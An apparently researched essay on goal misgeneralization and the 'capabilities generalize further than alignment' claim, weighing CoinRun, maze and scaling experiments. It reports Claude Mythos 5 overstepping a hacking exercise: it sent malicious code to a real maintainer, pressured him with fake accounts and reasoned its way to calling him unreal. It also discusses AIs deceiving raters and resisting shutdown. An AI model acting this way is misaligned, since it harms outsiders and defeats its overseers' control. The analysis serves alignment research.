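A model that picks the same wrong option every time has bias but no variance, which measures how much its answers scatter. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.04 is variance, so its incoherence is 20%. A larger model with an error of 0.05, of which 0.03 is variance, has an incoherence of 60%, even though its bias and variance are both lower.

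They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more erratic, though about equally accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

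Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. This is the reverse of the asymmetry claim, and few other experiments have tested for this pattern.

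It is still a weak counterexample. The training data consistently demonstrated the correct objective and contained no proxy that these networks could have learned instead. In the question-answering tests, a model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry has a high bias but doesn't necessarily have a goal. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were essentially sound, but they worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

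### Mythos 5 in a UK government test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a long hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

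Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it still attacked in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction in the summary not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

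In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 8% for the six other models. The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did so rarely or never. But they were also more likely to identify the scenarios as alignment tests, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

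Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. It made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did. The one-sided errors and their higher rate in a more capable model suggest that Mythos 5 didn't simply misread the task, which would have been a failure of competence. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but concede that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

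The behaviour fits Shah and colleagues' description of goal misgeneralization fairly well. The model could identify the limits of the exercise, and changing its instructions usually made it stay within them. Its behaviour was consistent with a different goal, completing the task by any available means. But goal misgeneralization also requires that the training feedback was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions when doing so helps them finish a task. The case is closer to specification gaming if training rewarded results obtained this way, and closer to goal misgeneralization if the reward was correct but training never included a situation where finishing the task meant harming an outsider. The AISI team did not have the detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model that it would need to tell which occurred.

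## Do the results support Lethalities 21 and 22?

When alignment researchers first listed the arguments for and against the asymmetry claim in June 2022, they counted the game experiments as weak support. The experiments showed little more than that people could build demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team went through Yudkowsky's list, and Lethalities 21 and 22 were among the points they disagreed about most. One member agreed with Lethality 21 outright. Another mostly agreed, but was hopeful that an AI might generalize alignment because humans can. On Lethality 22, one member thought that "help this agent" looked like a fairly simple core of alignment. The team also noticed that people often accepted a point as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied.

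Yudkowsky also claims that many alignment problems won't appear naturally in weaker systems. One team member replied in the survey that researchers can look for early examples, and gave goal misgeneralization as one. The experiments are good early examples, but using them to support the asymmetry claim takes several more steps.

### How often does it happen?

Shah and colleagues found two of their examples, the agent that follows the wrong guide and the possible case of InstructGPT, in systems that other people had trained for other purposes. Unlike the examples the team designed to show the failure, these two suggest that it can arise without anyone intending it. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody counted the systems that didn't fail. The theory doesn't show this either. Shah and colleagues point out that it only establishes that training could produce either goal. The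 outcome depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions more readily than others.

Langosco and colleagues give a reason to expect the failure to be common. They list two preconditions: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They argue that almost every real-world problem meets the first, and that complex environments are full of proxies. They also expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because a proxy may depend on simpler features or be something the agent can achieve more often. The argument is sensible, but the two conditions don't guarantee the failure, and the team didn't measure how often they lead to it.

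Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak, and much weaker than the evidence for specification gaming. One database held over 70 examples of specification gaming. All the cases of goal misgeneralization she found were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test. They also showed only behaviour, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of Shah's paper and one of six researchers Hadshar interviewed, said the systems might just be following a wrong heuristic.

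Hadshar adds that outside the laboratory a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. A system that learns to call a tumour malignant when there is a ruler in the photograph will be bad at diagnosis, so nobody is likely to deploy it. She leaves open why the evidence was weak. The systems of 2023 may not have been goal-directed enough to show the problem clearly, or the problem may not affect AI systems to a harmful degree. The Mythos 5 incident has since involved real people outside the exercise, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it is a case of goal misgeneralization without knowing how the company trained the model.

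Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He thinks Yudkowsky's case makes misaligned goals plausible, but doesn't see how it makes them extremely likely. One of his reasons is that taking over the world requires goals with a much longer horizon than the tasks developers might train a model on, which might last a week or a month at most. He would expect such a model to learn to cheat within that span. He concedes that short-term cheating might generalize into longer-term goals, but doesn't consider that the default prediction.

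### Do goals fail more often than capabilities?

Even a high rate of goal misgeneralization wouldn't establish that capabilities generalize further than goals, because the definition of goal misgeneralization excludes every case where the system lost its skills. Shah and colleagues included only examples where the model visibly retained capabilities, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often capabilities fail. The CoinRun experiment recorded both capability failures and goal failures, but on different sets of levels.

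The design of the games is another problem for this evidence. CoinRun's training levels varied in their obstacles and layouts, which taught the agent to jump and dodge. The coin's position never varied, so the agent had no need to look for it. An agent trained instead on a handful of layouts, with the coin in a different place each time, might well learn to seek the coin but fail at unfamiliar obstacles. If so, CoinRun would show that agents generalize across whatever their training varied, which applies equally to skills and goals.

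Defenders of the asymmetry claim can reply that real training is lopsided in the same way. Nearly any data teaches a model something useful about thinking. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would still know more than before. Data about what people want is scarcer and costs more, and a mistake in it can teach the wrong thing. This argument seems to deserve more weight than the experiments do, but it is about data and budgets, and developers can spend more on data about what people want. CoinRun illustrates what lopsided training does, but it can't show how lopsided an advanced model's training is.

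It is also unclear that anything in CoinRun failed to generalize. The agent learned to go right, and it went right in every new level, even through a wall. If it had never learned the goal of getting the coin, that goal couldn't have broken down under the shift. Soares predicts something different. He imagines a team that trains an AI in many games and gets it to follow objectives stated in English and to let certain characters remove it from play. Everything appears to work until the AI's abilities leap forward. It then starts to resist being shut down, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, while its training against wishful thinking still holds. In this story, good behaviour that the team had observed across many settings breaks down *because* the system became more capable. None of the game experiments included such a leap. Emergent misalignment does involve the loss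 of good behaviour, but further training on odd data causes it, without a jump in ability.

Some of the concern about goal misgeneralization, including Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's, doesn't depend on it being the more common failure. Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. That is a good reason to study the failure even if it turns out to be rare, but the severity of the failure isn't evidence that capabilities generalize further than goals.

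### Lethality 21: does training correct beliefs but not goals?

The experiments clearly confirm one part of Lethality 21. If two goals earn the same reward on every training level, the reward does not favor the intended one.

But training can also leave false beliefs uncorrected. The critic in CoinRun predicted a high reward at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, which is a false belief about where reward comes from. Neither this belief nor the actor's habit of running right had ever hurt the agent's performance in training, so training corrected neither. Lethality 21 depends on a contrast between corrected beliefs and uncorrected goals, which this agent doesn't show.

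Critics also deny that wrong goals escape correction in practice. Developers train language models on people's judgements of their answers, so a bad rating for a harmful answer updates the model, just as a wrong prediction does. On this view, human preferences "hit back" too, and developers can keep adding examples of safe conduct, increasingly with help from AI. The CoinRun results give the critics some support, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the goal the agents learned.

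Yudkowsky answers that the loss function hits back, not alignment. The loss function is the formula for the score that training tries to reduce, and it doesn't capture what people want. An AI that deceives its raters gets better ratings, and one that seized control of its reward would get the best score. He adds that a loss function that did capture what people want would make alignment easier but still not easy, since the system could learn to pursue something else. The experiments support only this last point. They used correct rewards, so they provide no evidence about AIs that fool their raters, which is specification gaming.

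Other critics think it is a mistake to ask whether a loss function captures a goal. Suppose someone wants a program that wins at tic-tac-toe as X, and sets the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Although this reward seems to match the goal exactly, a system could also get the 1 by tampering with the record of the game, or play perfectly in training and do something terrible later. Nobody worries about this with an actual tic-tac-toe program, because training on that reward reliably produces something that plays tic-tac-toe. These critics see a reward as a tool for shaping a network, and think researchers should study which habits each update strengthens. On this view, the maze experiments that trace how agents come to prefer crosses or red objects are more informative than CoinRun, because they are attempts to predict what an agent will learn from a given course of training.

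Some defenders argue that the weakness is the developers' judgement. Developers repair a reward when they notice it producing bad behaviour, so their judgement is ultimately the feedback that matters, and people often fail to recognize problems even in hindsight. One proposed remedy is to have AI systems help, for instance by pointing out flaws in each other's answers, so that oversight improves along with capabilities. The defenders reply that people would still have to judge the quality of that help. CoinRun can't inform this dispute, because anyone watching can see the agent run past the coin.

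### Can designers anticipate what to vary?

Critics who cite the 2% result tend to overlook that Langosco's team already knew to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every relevant kind of variety, since designers often fail to do so even in image classification. Many features of the world stay fixed during training without anyone choosing them. For most of training, for example, there is no major world war and clean water is cheap in rich countries. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. When the pandemic comes, the assistant knows she would prefer a video call, but it tries to talk her into going out and falsely assures her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

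A designer might not need to foresee the change if the system could detect that its training was consistent with more than one goal. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models' outputs differ. But the outputs may differ on almost everything in a new situation, and a system that keeps stopping to ask isn't much use.

Unforeseen changes can break capabilities too, as they did when DeepMind's researchers turned an agent's view upside down. Defenders of Lethality 21 therefore need a reason why capabilities would recover and goals would not. Their best argument is that capable agents fix their own mistakes. Suppose a model has learned a false rule from its training data, that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2. It uses the rule while designing a bridge, and the bridge collapses in simulation.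 Because the model's goal is a bridge that stands, it looks for the error and drops the rule. Now suppose training also gave it the goal of making users depend on it. It may notice this goal, but no test like the bridge simulation would show it that the goal is wrong. It can only judge the goal by its other goals. Similarly, people learn to calm their nerves before an exam because nerves hurt their performance, but they don't give up contraception when they learn that evolution selected for reproduction.

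This argument supports Lethality 21 better than anything in the original experiments, which barely test it. The CoinRun agent's network was fixed by the time of the test, and it had no memory that would let it notice a mistake, so it could repair neither its skills nor its goal. The agent that followed the wrong guide is a better test. It could see its rewards turning negative and still didn't change course, although it had never practised distrusting a guide. Mythos 5 is a better test still, because its errors about whether the maintainer was real all favoured carrying on with the task, and an agent bent on finishing has no motive to find such errors.

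Critics can reply that a system that doesn't revise its goals to suit anyone else won't revise good goals either. An AI that cared about honesty halfway through its training would have a reason to steer its later development so that it stayed honest, because becoming dishonest would defeat what it cares about. Such steering would preserve whichever goal arrived first, so the outcome would depend on what early training instils. This argument isn't conclusive, since a half-formed goal may be too weak or vague for the AI to protect, but it means that a lack of self-correction doesn't by itself favour bad goals over good ones.

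### Lethality 22: is there a simple core of intelligence but not of alignment?

The game-playing agents don't have general intelligence, so they can't show whether general intelligence has a simple core. One candidate is a general procedure for finding actions that achieve an objective. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate or address networks that learn to run their own optimization process.

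Supporters of Lethality 22 often argue from description length. If the principles of good thinking have a short description and "do what people want" has a long one, a training process that favours simple solutions will find intelligence first. Critics usually reply that a capable model has already learned a great deal about what people want, so training only has to direct it towards that knowledge. They compare the millions of dollars it cost to train the language model GPT-3 with the thousands it took to fine-tune it to summarize text.

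One result from the mazes resembles what Lethality 22 predicts. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed only in their random seeds, yet they could navigate well and still prefer different objects. That looks like skill converging while the goal varies freely, as in Soares's picture of a capabilities well that leaves the goal open. But finding objects in a small maze requires far less than general intelligence, and the researchers didn't check whether the agents' internal mechanisms had converged. The preferences of Brown and Young's agents followed fairly predictably from their training, which suggests that the goal isn't entirely free.

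Human evolution therefore remains the main evidence for Lethality 22. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that comparing it with AI training doesn't make much sense. Evolution acted on the genome, which only indirectly shapes how a brain learns, whereas developers adjust the whole trained system directly. Other critics prefer to compare AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime from the brain's own reward system. This is closer to reinforcement learning, and it has happened billions of times. But people don't end up simply pursuing their brain's reward signal either, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter in the critics' favour. Still, the less one trusts the analogy with evolution, the more the asymmetry claim depends on experiments with trained networks.

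Beren Millidge goes further than Pope and reverses the claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from a conjecture, made in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that the model that scores answers usually generalizes better than the model that writes them. The scoring part is often a small addition to a large network, and it works well without much effort. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Uncertainty about what is good is also easier to handle, since a system can assume that a doubtful outcome is bad, but such caution won't tell it how to build anything.

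These are good reasons to expect that capable models will *understand* human values, but they don't show that the models will act on those values. Millidge admits that he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habit. He also warns that a model trained hard against a weaker scoring model may find bad answers that score well. Soares had already discounted good answers to moral questions for a similar reason. Rohin Shah is far more optimistic than Soares, but he told 80,000 Hours that he isn't much reassured by the good behaviour of current models either, because the problems that worry him begin when people can no longer follow what a model is doing.

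In 2023, Jacob Hilton, another of the researchers Hadshar interviewed, observed that nobody had yet seen a system misgeneralize at a high level of abstraction, which was expected because no system could reason at that level. Mythos 5 can reason at that level, and its replayed runs directly test whether it acts on its judgments. It continued attacking even in conditions where it usually called the attack harmful if asked.
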